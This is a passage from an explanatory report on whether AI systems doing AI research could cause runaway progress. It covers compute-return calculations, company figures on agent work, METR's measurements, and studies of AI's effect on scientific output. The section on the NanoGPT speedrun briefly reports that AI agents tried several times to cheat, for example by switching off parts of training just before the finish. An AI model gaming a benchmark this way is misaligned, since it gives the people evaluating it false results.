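2. Across past models, each doubling of training computation went with a rise of about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. They assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms has the same effect.
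3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn at least double research effort. With continuous compounding, that is about 15% more effort for each point.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this requirement with the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, the evidence did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of the required 15%. Meeting the requirement would have taken an almost twelvefold increase.

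Even 9% is probably too high. It relies on the engineers' own impressions, and technical workers in a survey reported a gain of only 1.4-fold to twofold, or between 2% and 4% a point. A gain in people's productivity also overstates the gain in research effort, because research needs computing as well. If labour accounts for a third of the effort, a fourfold gain in every researcher's productivity increases total effort by only about 60%.

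The average might still hide a recent acceleration. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, each of those points added about 17%, which is more than required. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The 15% requirement is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, but Ho and colleagues' more recent central estimate is sixfold, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of tenfold. The table shows what each rate would imply if the rest of the calculation stayed the same.

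| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research effort | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The requirement is about equal to the most generous estimate of AI's current contribution under the sixfold figure, and below it under the tenfold figure. But the requirement could also be higher. Work that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that part of the gain in algorithms depended on companies building larger models, and would shrink if computing power stopped growing. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms have not sped up to match, the returns to that effort have fallen.

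How researchers count effort can by itself reverse the result. Tadepalli counts only staff and gets efficiency returns of 1.07. Using the threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues assume for staff and experiments together, he would have got about 0.84. Two of the nine authors, Cunningham and Whitfill, called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

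Chan and colleagues agree that the loop has not reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite the July version of the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, so this is not independent evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Those figures would replace some of the weakest guesses in these models. Chan and colleagues suggest instead that policymakers consider requiring companies to report such figures to governments and outside auditors.

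### Spurts and narrow gains

A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues consider software with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part accounts for half the cost of training a model, training would still cost half as much as before even if AI made its part free. Progress would then depend on the other part. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that uses a chip at 50% of its full speed can become at most twice as fast. In either case, progress would speed up only temporarily, though it could look like the beginning of an explosion while the speedup lasted.

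Money can extend such a spurt, because better AI systems bring in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to build still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues show that this wider loop can sustain an acceleration even when software alone could not. It is slower, though, because companies have to build data centres and find customers. Local opposition can also block construction, and it stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

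Acceleration in AI research might also do little for other sciences. AI systems improve fastest on tasks where they can check their own results, such as making code run faster or proving theorems. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid acceleration is more likely in the near term in these narrow abilities than in the broad abilities that most work requires. An AI system might make itself much cheaper to run and much better at programming without getting better at judging which disease mechanism a laboratory should study for the next five years. A company could then have a rapidly growing supply of AI researchers for software and mathematics, but far fewer that biologists would trust to make such judgements.

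## What AI research labour has produced so far

The fullest records of AI systems doing research come from AI companies, which use their own systems to build the next ones. These companies can easily count inputs, such as how many hours their AI agents run and what that costs. Measuring how much this speeds up research is much harder, and few outsiders have had enough access to try.

### Hours, money and code

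At Anthropic, AI agents worked more hours than the staff for the first time in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. These figures come from an internal study that Anthropic published in October, which Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* summarises. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also based on the company's own count, reports that in mid-August agents in its research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work.

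An hour of agent time does not equal an hour of a researcher's time. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on the same Anthropic study, points out that agent hours measure computing and tool use rather than work shown to be useful.

Counting money gives a lower figure than counting hours. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000, so the average was at least $940. If a researcher costs $150 an hour, or $1,200 a day, this AI use was equivalent to at least 0.8 extra researchers per human researcher. The spending is recent. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart on which the median was near zero in February and about $150 in June. It rose sharply in late July, and he guesses this was because staff had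 gained access to GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Anthropic's use of its own models has grown even faster. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports figures from the documents Anthropic filed before going public. The monthly value of Claude's work inside the company, at list prices, first exceeded staff costs, not counting pay in shares, in April 2026. That value rose more than 250-fold between January and September. It would have risen about ninefold in those eight months at the 25-fold yearly rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate for AI research effort. A company can increase its internal use this fast only by devoting a growing share of its computing power to it, which it cannot keep doing for long.

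The amount of code has risen sharply too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a few per cent of the code the company adopted before February 2025, more than 80% in May 2026, and more than 90% by September. Engineers each added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and more than 45 times as much in the third quarter. Code is probably a poor measure of research, since by that measure these engineers became more than five times as productive within three months. Anthropic says even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

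Two 2026 studies of software development, by He and colleagues and by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found that activity rose more than the number of finished products. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and fit it together with everything else. Anthropic's staff told the company that checking and coordination were becoming serious limits. In some teams, reading everything that Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week. Business Today reports that the agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond.

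### Work that AI leads

Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude can do with little help. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" at AL4, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

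Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks drawn from internal messages and documents, which it sorted into 542 categories at several levels of detail. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models assigned the ratings. Anthropic's models therefore rated their own contribution, and no outsider has confirmed the result. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access comparable to its employees'.

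Even if the ratings are right, the 26% figure is not enough to calculate how much faster research goes. That also depends heavily on how much time collaboration saves, which the index does not measure. Suppose the ratings match shares of researchers' time, and the 26% of work that Claude leads takes people no time. If the roughly 64% on which it only collaborates takes half as long as before, and the remaining 10% takes just as long, each researcher gets about 2.4 times as much done. If collaboration saves only a fifth of the time, each researcher gets about 1.6 times as much done.

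OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This too is the company's own judgement, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

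### Anthropic's tests of research skill

Anthropic also tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing what it does. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that nobody should expect the same speedup in real training.

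Another project left more of the decisions to the agents. They had to find out how well a weaker AI model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results from 0%, meaning that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, meaning that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, and their time would have cost about $12,000 at $150 an hour. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

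Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the work had turned out, preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

The comparison favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the person had done badly. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Together, the two results imply that Mythos Preview would beat a researcher more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor, which is probably not true of Anthropic's staff.

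### Longer tasks than the test can measure

Outside the companies, METR tracks the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours, close to the most its existing tasks could measure.

METR needs tasks on both sides of the point where a model starts to fail. When a model completes nearly every task, the estimate depends on the few longest ones, and one more success or failure can change it a lot. To measure stronger models properly, METR would need many tasks that take a person several days or weeks. Such tasks are expensive to create because skilled people have to do them first to establish how long they take.

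A model with a 16-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace a researcher for two working days. At OpenAI, people had to help with most of the successful tasks that were 4 to 8 hours long, though some of those tasks date from early 2026, when agents were weaker.

### The price of a 1% improvement

METR has since tried measuring improvement for money spent, which does not require a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this measure, the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which people and an AI system improve something by the same amount. The system usually does better on smaller budgets, and people do better on larger ones.

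METR estimated how much work went into the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and 2026, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, in 82 steps. METR asked two of the most active contributors how long their improvements had taken and had an AI model estimate the same thing. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, including time spent on ideas that failed, which would cost about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

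The agents started from the record of March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per attempt on computing and running the AI. METR's checks confirmed no improvement from two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so the best agent could match people only on gains of up to about 1.3%. METR estimates that all the human work on the contest would have cost about $250,000.

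These costs are rough. A 33-fold speedup equals about 350 successive gains of 1%, which at $2,500 each would cost nearly $900,000. Either the early gains were much cheaper or one of METR's estimates is far too high or low. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but he described most of them as adjustments to settings. The agents tried several times to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

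METR did not test newer models such as Opus 5, which might do much better. It also tested agents working alone, whereas researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. A good researcher who knows when to use an agent could get more from the same budget than either could alone. However, METR notes that in some of its earlier work, people with AI did worse than people without it.

### Picking the low apples

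Anthropic's models made training code 52 times as fast, but METR's agents gained at most 1.5% on a similar task. The two tests used different models and different code. Anthropic's starting code also left a lot of room for improvement, while hundreds of hours of human work had already gone into METR's.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but can reach only the low apples, while a person picks slowly but can reach them all. If the robot can reach a share lambda of the apples (not the lambda that stands for duplication), then

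apples remaining = lambda × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − lambda) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are how fast each finds apples per unit of spending. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

The table shows an invented case in which agents can reach 40% of the apples and pick ten times as fast as people for the same money (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1).

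| Units spent | Apples picked if agents work alone | Apples picked if people work alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 38% | 26% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |
| 20 | 40% | 86% |

After one unit of spending, the agents look more than twice as good as people. After five units the two are level, and more spending on agents adds almost nothing. The best plan is to spend the first 1.8 units on agents and the rest on people. With a budget of ten units, this plan picks 71% of the apples, compared with 63% for people alone.

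In this example, agents can never be worth more than about five units of spending on people, however long they run. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in March 2026, agents could improve leading algorithms as much as a professional would in about a week, but elsewhere in the same note they say around a month, so the estimate is very rough. They are clear, though, that two agents, or one agent running twice, would not achieve twice as much.

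Here, each new AI model brings a single jump in progress, after which people continue at their old pace from a more advanced point. In the usual models of automated research, by contrast, better AI makes progress permanently faster. If companies release better AI models every few months, a series of single jumps can look like steady acceleration, but the apparent acceleration would end if the AI models stopped improving.

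The NanoGPT contest fits the pattern. One human contributor developed Muon, a new method for adjusting a model during training, which cut training time by 21% and was later adopted by developers of much larger models. Two contributions from AI systems cut training time by about 1.2% and 0.9% by applying standard programming techniques. In a separate project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model over two days. The agent kept about 20 of them, which together cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these improvements himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking.

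Small improvements can be valuable when they affect a lot of computing. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, sped up an important part of training Google's Gemini models by 23%. It also found a better way to schedule work across data centres, which freed 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

The model has a weakness as an explanation: Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as one that an agent can reach, so any discovery an agent makes, however deep, counts as a low apple. Researchers can test the model's prediction that a second run adds much less than the first. The model also leaves out the possibility that one discovery makes others easier, as when a new method leaves many settings to adjust. Agents would then have new low apples to pick after each human breakthrough.

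### Open problems and unpublished questions

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and by early 2026 people using AI had solved about fifty of them. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician whom Cunningham and Shetty quote, said about six hundred remained and AI had been good at finding the easiest ones. He expected each improved model to solve a few more. He also said AI tools tend either to solve a problem or to fail completely, and rarely make partial progress that mathematicians can build on.

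A list of solved problems does not show how many attempts failed or what the attempts cost. Epoch AI's set of 68 open Erdős problems has fixed budgets, which makes it easier to compare models fairly and to see whether new models solve problems that earlier ones could not.

Outside mathematics, experts also have to judge whether the method suits the question and whether the result matters. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported tests in which agents worked on questions that researchers had answered but not yet published, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers who had originally answered the questions rejected the agents' results. These researchers may have preferred their own approach, but they also knew best where an answer could go wrong. Like OpenAI's figures, the result suggests that agents are much better at carrying out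 research than at deciding what counts as a convincing answer.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

Anthropic had earlier reported that it had not found a sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. Its staff were more optimistic, estimating a fourfold gain in March 2026. By October, some respondents to informal polls thought Claude let them work up to 12 times as fast.

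METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the size of the staff survey and how Anthropic had asked the questions. It also said Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research a lot long before fully automating it.

METR then made its own estimate, with far more access than outsiders usually get. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it examined Anthropic's training records, computing power and results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible after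 allowing for other uncertainties. It found that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research.

This is the best available estimate of what AI research labour has achieved inside a company, but readers have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR measured progress with Anthropic's own index of test results. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate how much the models have improved. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the present look fast.

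The effect of AI is also hard to separate from the effect of Anthropic's growth. Its total staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Some of that growth fell within the earlier period, so it does not by itself explain an acceleration, but it makes the 80% figure uncertain.

The estimated speedup is far smaller than the increase in activity. Each engineer was adding more than 45 times as much code as in 2024, while the models were improving less than twice as fast as before. The estimate is also consistent with Anthropic's earlier finding. If 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, then AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling.

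### How close this is to parity

METR's estimate allows a rough calculation of how close Anthropic's own research is to parity, the point at which AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. The table shows how much human research effort would have had to rise to match AI's contribution, for three values of lambda, the duplication effect. The calculation assumes that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration throughout METR's wider range.

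| METR's estimate of the acceleration | Part due to AI | Equivalent rise in effort, lambda 1 | Lambda 0.75 | Lambda 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1.24-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 1.9-fold | 1.72-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.1-fold | 3.0-fold |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.6-fold | 6.8-fold |

At the usual lambda of 0.75, METR's central estimate corresponds to slightly more than a doubling of research effort. By this definition, AI had roughly reached parity inside Anthropic by October 2026. AI's true contribution could be higher, because part of AI progress comes from larger computers. If that part grew no faster than before, research must have sped up by more than 1.9 times. AI's contribution would be lower if the index overstates the models' improvement.

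AI is still far from the stricter version of parity, in which it can do nearly all the thinking that research requires. According to METR, Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, and most of the acceleration does not come from AI working alone. Without the researchers, nobody would choose the problems or reject bad results. But METR saw signs that fully independent AI work could soon matter more.

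The contribution is also small compared with all the research in the world. Suppose that the leading AI companies employ 10,000 researchers between them, and that AI now contributes as much as all of them do. AI's contribution would then equal 0.1% of the effort of the world's roughly ten million researchers. It would have to grow another thousandfold to match them, which would take about two years at 25-fold growth a year and three years at tenfold growth. Counting whatever AI already contributes to other sciences would shorten these estimates. They also assume that future systems will help chemists and doctors as much as current ones help programmers, and if they do not, matching the world's researchers will take longer.

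## Whether more research output means more knowledge

If AI comes to help chemists and doctors as much as it now helps programmers, the first visible result will be more papers. People will know more only if someone checks, understands and builds on those papers. In July 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Could AI slow science?* that AI is likely to widen the gap between what scientists publish and what they learn.

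### Why more papers could slow science

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the production-progress gap, in which papers multiply faster than breakthroughs. Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900. But in one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. Other researchers have found that a shrinking share of papers are "disruptive", meaning that later papers cite them without also citing the work those disruptive papers built on.

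These measures are rough. The AlphaFold paper, for example, was not disruptive by the citation measure. They also mostly show that progress per paper has fallen, which can happen when great discoveries continue at a steady rate while the number of papers grows. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the trend in total progress is less clear than the trend relative to inputs.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the rising difficulty of finding ideas only partly explains the slowdown, because new fields such as genetics and computer science keep supplying easy problems. They blame limited attention more. A scientist can read only so many papers a year, and when too many appear, readers stick to the famous ones and miss unfamiliar ideas. Universities make this worse by hiring and promoting people for how much they publish, which rewards safe projects.

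In the idea production function, this would mean lambda falls as the number of papers grows. At a lambda of zero, extra researchers would add nothing, and below zero they would slow progress. But this cannot fully explain falling research productivity, because productivity also fell steeply at chip companies, which make their money from chips, not papers.

If attention is the limit, AI that makes papers easier to produce does not help. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to adding lanes to a highway when the queue is at the toll booth. They also expect AI to add errors, because scientists rarely test their software as thoroughly as companies do and reviewers rarely look at the code. They found that, even before language models, misuse of machine learning had caused errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields.

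They also worry that AI will produce answers without understanding. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' movements accurately by adding more and more small circles to their orbits. The model with the Sun at the centre replaced theirs because it was simpler, not because it predicted better. If AI makes a wrong theory's predictions accurate enough, scientists may keep the theory for longer.

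Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from mathematics, the theory of foliations, which William Thurston worked on as a graduate student. He proved many of its most important theorems in papers that others found hard to follow. Students then avoided the field, although interesting questions remained. An AI system that solved a field's main problems without explaining them could have the same effect. Explanations matter less where people mainly need something that works, such as a weather forecast, but even there, understanding why a method works helps researchers decide what to try next.

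A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum fairly objected that the essay is about systems like the language models of July 2025, while people who predict a century of progress in a decade mean much more capable ones. An AI scientist that could read every paper would not be limited by human attention, and it might develop better theories itself. The essay's argument is therefore stronger for the years before such systems exist, when AI can write papers more easily than it can judge them.

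### A limit on checking

Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers a year and its reviewers have 6,000 hours to check them, or six hours per paper. If AI helps authors write 3,000 papers a year and the reviewers' total hours stay the same, each paper gets two hours.

Suppose also that one paper in five has a serious flaw and that reviewers catch 80% of the flaws in six hours of review. If they catch the same share of the remaining flaws each hour, they catch about 42% in two hours. The table assumes that they reject every flawed paper they catch and accept all the sound ones.

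| | 1,000 papers | 3,000 papers, same review hours | 3,000 papers, three times the review hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per paper | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Sound papers accepted | 800 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Flawed papers accepted | 40 | 351 | 120 |
| Flawed share of accepted papers | 5% | 13% | 5% |

With the same review hours, the field gets three times as many sound papers but almost nine times as many flawed ones. Keeping the flawed share at 5% would take another 12,000 hours of checking. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might do this checking. Two projects, Black Spatula and YesNoError, already use AI to look for errors in papers, and Narayanan and Kapoor have built tests of how well AI agents can reproduce published results.

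*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI feedback on 31,020 preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. In 2024 the researchers emailed authors AI-written comments on about half the papers, chosen at random, and sent nothing about the rest. Over the next month, authors who were sent comments posted 12.55% more revised versions than the others. Because the papers were chosen at random, this difference does not come from keener authors choosing to use AI.

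The effect was small in absolute terms, about one extra revision for every 200 papers, but many authors may never have opened the email, and today's models are much stronger. The experiment shows that AI comments can prompt authors to revise, but it did not measure whether the revised papers were more often correct.

AI agents could also do much of the work of rerunning published analyses when the data and code are available. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) reports on repeated analyses of 110 articles, all from journals that require authors to share their data. But in a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, no data or code was shared for 93% of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share them. And checking whether an experiment gives the same result a second time requires repeating the experiment, not just the analysis.

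More AI review also helps less if the author and reviewer use the same model, because the model may miss the same errors in review that it missed during writing.

### Studies of scientists who use AI

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the largest study of AI use in science. It covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. To find the papers that used AI, Hao and colleagues trained a language model called BERT to recognise them from their titles and abstracts, and checked its classifications against human experts’ judgements. The model identified 310,957 papers, 0.75% of the total. Most of the AI methods in these papers were older kinds of machine learning, such as programs that sort data into categories.

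Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But their papers covered a narrower range of topics. The researchers represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and measured how far samples of papers spread from their centre. Papers that used AI spread 4.63% less than others. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. The researchers suggest that AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data.

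Selection could explain part of the difference in output. Scientists with more money, larger groups or better data may be more likely to use AI, and would publish more even without it. Prolific scientists also have more chances to be counted as users. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, a scientist with three papers would have a 3% chance of being counted as a user and one with 30 papers would have a 26% chance, even if AI saved neither of them any time.

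The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. In an earlier version of the study, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) put the increase in papers at 67%, much less than threefold.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, which Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) published in *Science*, examines AI-assisted writing, a newer use of AI. They collected 2.1 million preprints from three online archives, from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI-assisted writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word choices in the two versions. They dated each scientist's adoption of AI from the first paper whose abstract looked AI-assisted.

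After scientists adopted AI, their output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, which covers mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, by 52.9% on the biology archive bioRxiv, and by 59.8% on the social science archive SSRN. The increase was largest for scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, as one would expect if AI mainly saves time on writing in English.

*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that this way of dating adoption makes output appear to rise even if AI has no effect. The month before adoption cannot contain a paper that the detector flagged, so it is more likely than other months to contain no papers, and an ordinary month looks productive by comparison. If p is the share of papers that the detector flags, the false rise is −ln(1 − p) on a log scale. At the two settings that Kusumegi and colleagues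 used in their reply, the detector flagged 14.7% and 5.4% of papers, which gives false rises of about 17% and 6%.

In that reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the problem is real but find that it does not account for the whole increase. When the comparison group was scientists who had not yet adopted AI or never did, output still rose by about 7%. They consider this a lower bound because some of the comparison group later adopted AI. A simple comparison of early 2022 with early 2024 gives a rise of 17% to 25%, but this also includes any general growth in publishing.

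These estimates are well below the original ones, and they still do not show that AI caused the increase. For example, a scientist may turn to AI because she already has three finished projects to write up. Both studies also count manuscripts, so they cannot show whether AI led to more discoveries or only to faster writing.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of getting through peer review among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers are losing polished prose as a rough sign of careful work just as they have more papers to judge. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers may rely more on an author's reputation instead, which would make it harder for unknown scientists to get attention.

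Their evidence on reading is more encouraging. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its Bing search engine in 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26.3% more often, relative to people who came through Google. Scientists who adopted AI also cited newer work that was no more famous than what they had cited before. This is evidence against the worry that AI search will send everyone to the same well-known papers.

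### Is science as a whole getting narrower?

The 4.63% difference compares papers that use AI with papers that do not, so it does not measure how much science has narrowed over time. Papers that used AI were under 1% of the total, and even if they cluster around popular topics, the rest of science can stay as varied as before.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. They measured variety by how little vocabulary two papers had in common. Variety barely changed in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the fall began long before ChatGPT. It seemed to fall faster after 2022 in the health and life sciences, but the faster fall disappeared when the researchers removed standard passages about licences and contributors that more journals had begun to include.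 Most other trends also continued as before. However, two randomly chosen papers share so few terms that the vocabulary measure could miss some narrowing within a specialism.

The effect may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes it easier to work on well-understood subjects, so scientists do more incremental research. They move to more novel questions only when AI becomes capable enough. That shift does not always speed up growth in these models, because scientists can spread out so far that knowledge becomes too sparse to build on. If Gans is right, a study that mostly covers older machine learning is a poor guide to how newer systems will affect research.

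### The materials study that MIT disowned

One paper seemed to offer much better evidence on the step from findings to useful results, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) says its data cannot be trusted. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT doctoral student in economics, posted the study of an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers in November 2024. He reported that teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the paper, and that the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress cited it.

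In May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the paper. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper, said that nobody should rely on the paper's findings.

The withdrawn paper had appeared to trace the effect of AI from discoveries to patents to new products inside one company. The studies by Hao and by Kusumegi cover far more scientists but measure only papers and citations, so they cannot replace it. The withdrawal leaves the size of AI's effect on new products unknown, but it does not show that AI fails to help materials scientists. Any forecast that used the paper's 44% or 17% figure needs another basis.

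### Which measures would show real acceleration

The measures closest to real progress take longest to respond. The lags in the table are rough and vary between fields.

| Measure | Rough lag after the research | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and preprints | Months | Counts flawed and trivial work |
| Findings that others replicate | 1 to 5 years | Scientists try to replicate few findings |
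| Success rate of drugs in human trials | 3 to 10 years | Depends on which drugs companies choose to test |
| Approved treatments | 10 years or more | Depends on regulators and funding |
| Nobel Prizes | Often more than 20 years | Few prizes, and changing tastes |
| Growth of total factor productivity | 10 years or more | Many causes besides research |

The lag between a discovery and its Nobel Prize has grown. In 1970, about 90% of prizewinning discoveries were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 only half were, according to figures from Clancy that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. This may mean that great discoveries have become rarer or that committees take longer to recognise them.

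These delays make it hard to rule out an acceleration today. A drug that an AI system proposed in 2024 would normally still be in testing in 2026, so the number of approved drugs is still a poor measure of AI's effect on medicine. If AI had chosen better drugs, the success rate in human trials would rise years before most of those drugs reached the market.

Productivity data are also noisy from year to year. If total factor productivity grows by 1.25% a year on average, but growth in any given year typically differs from that average by 1.5 percentage points, statisticians would need about six years of data to be reasonably sure that growth had doubled. They could detect a tenfold acceleration within one year, once it had reached the wider economy.

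Replication could give an earlier answer. Researchers could draw random samples of papers written with and without AI, repeat the experiments, and compare the share of results that hold up. They would also need to look at the number of reliable findings. If AI tripled the number of papers while the share that replicate fell from 60% to 40%, scientists would have twice as many reliable findings as before and 4.5 times as many unreliable ones.
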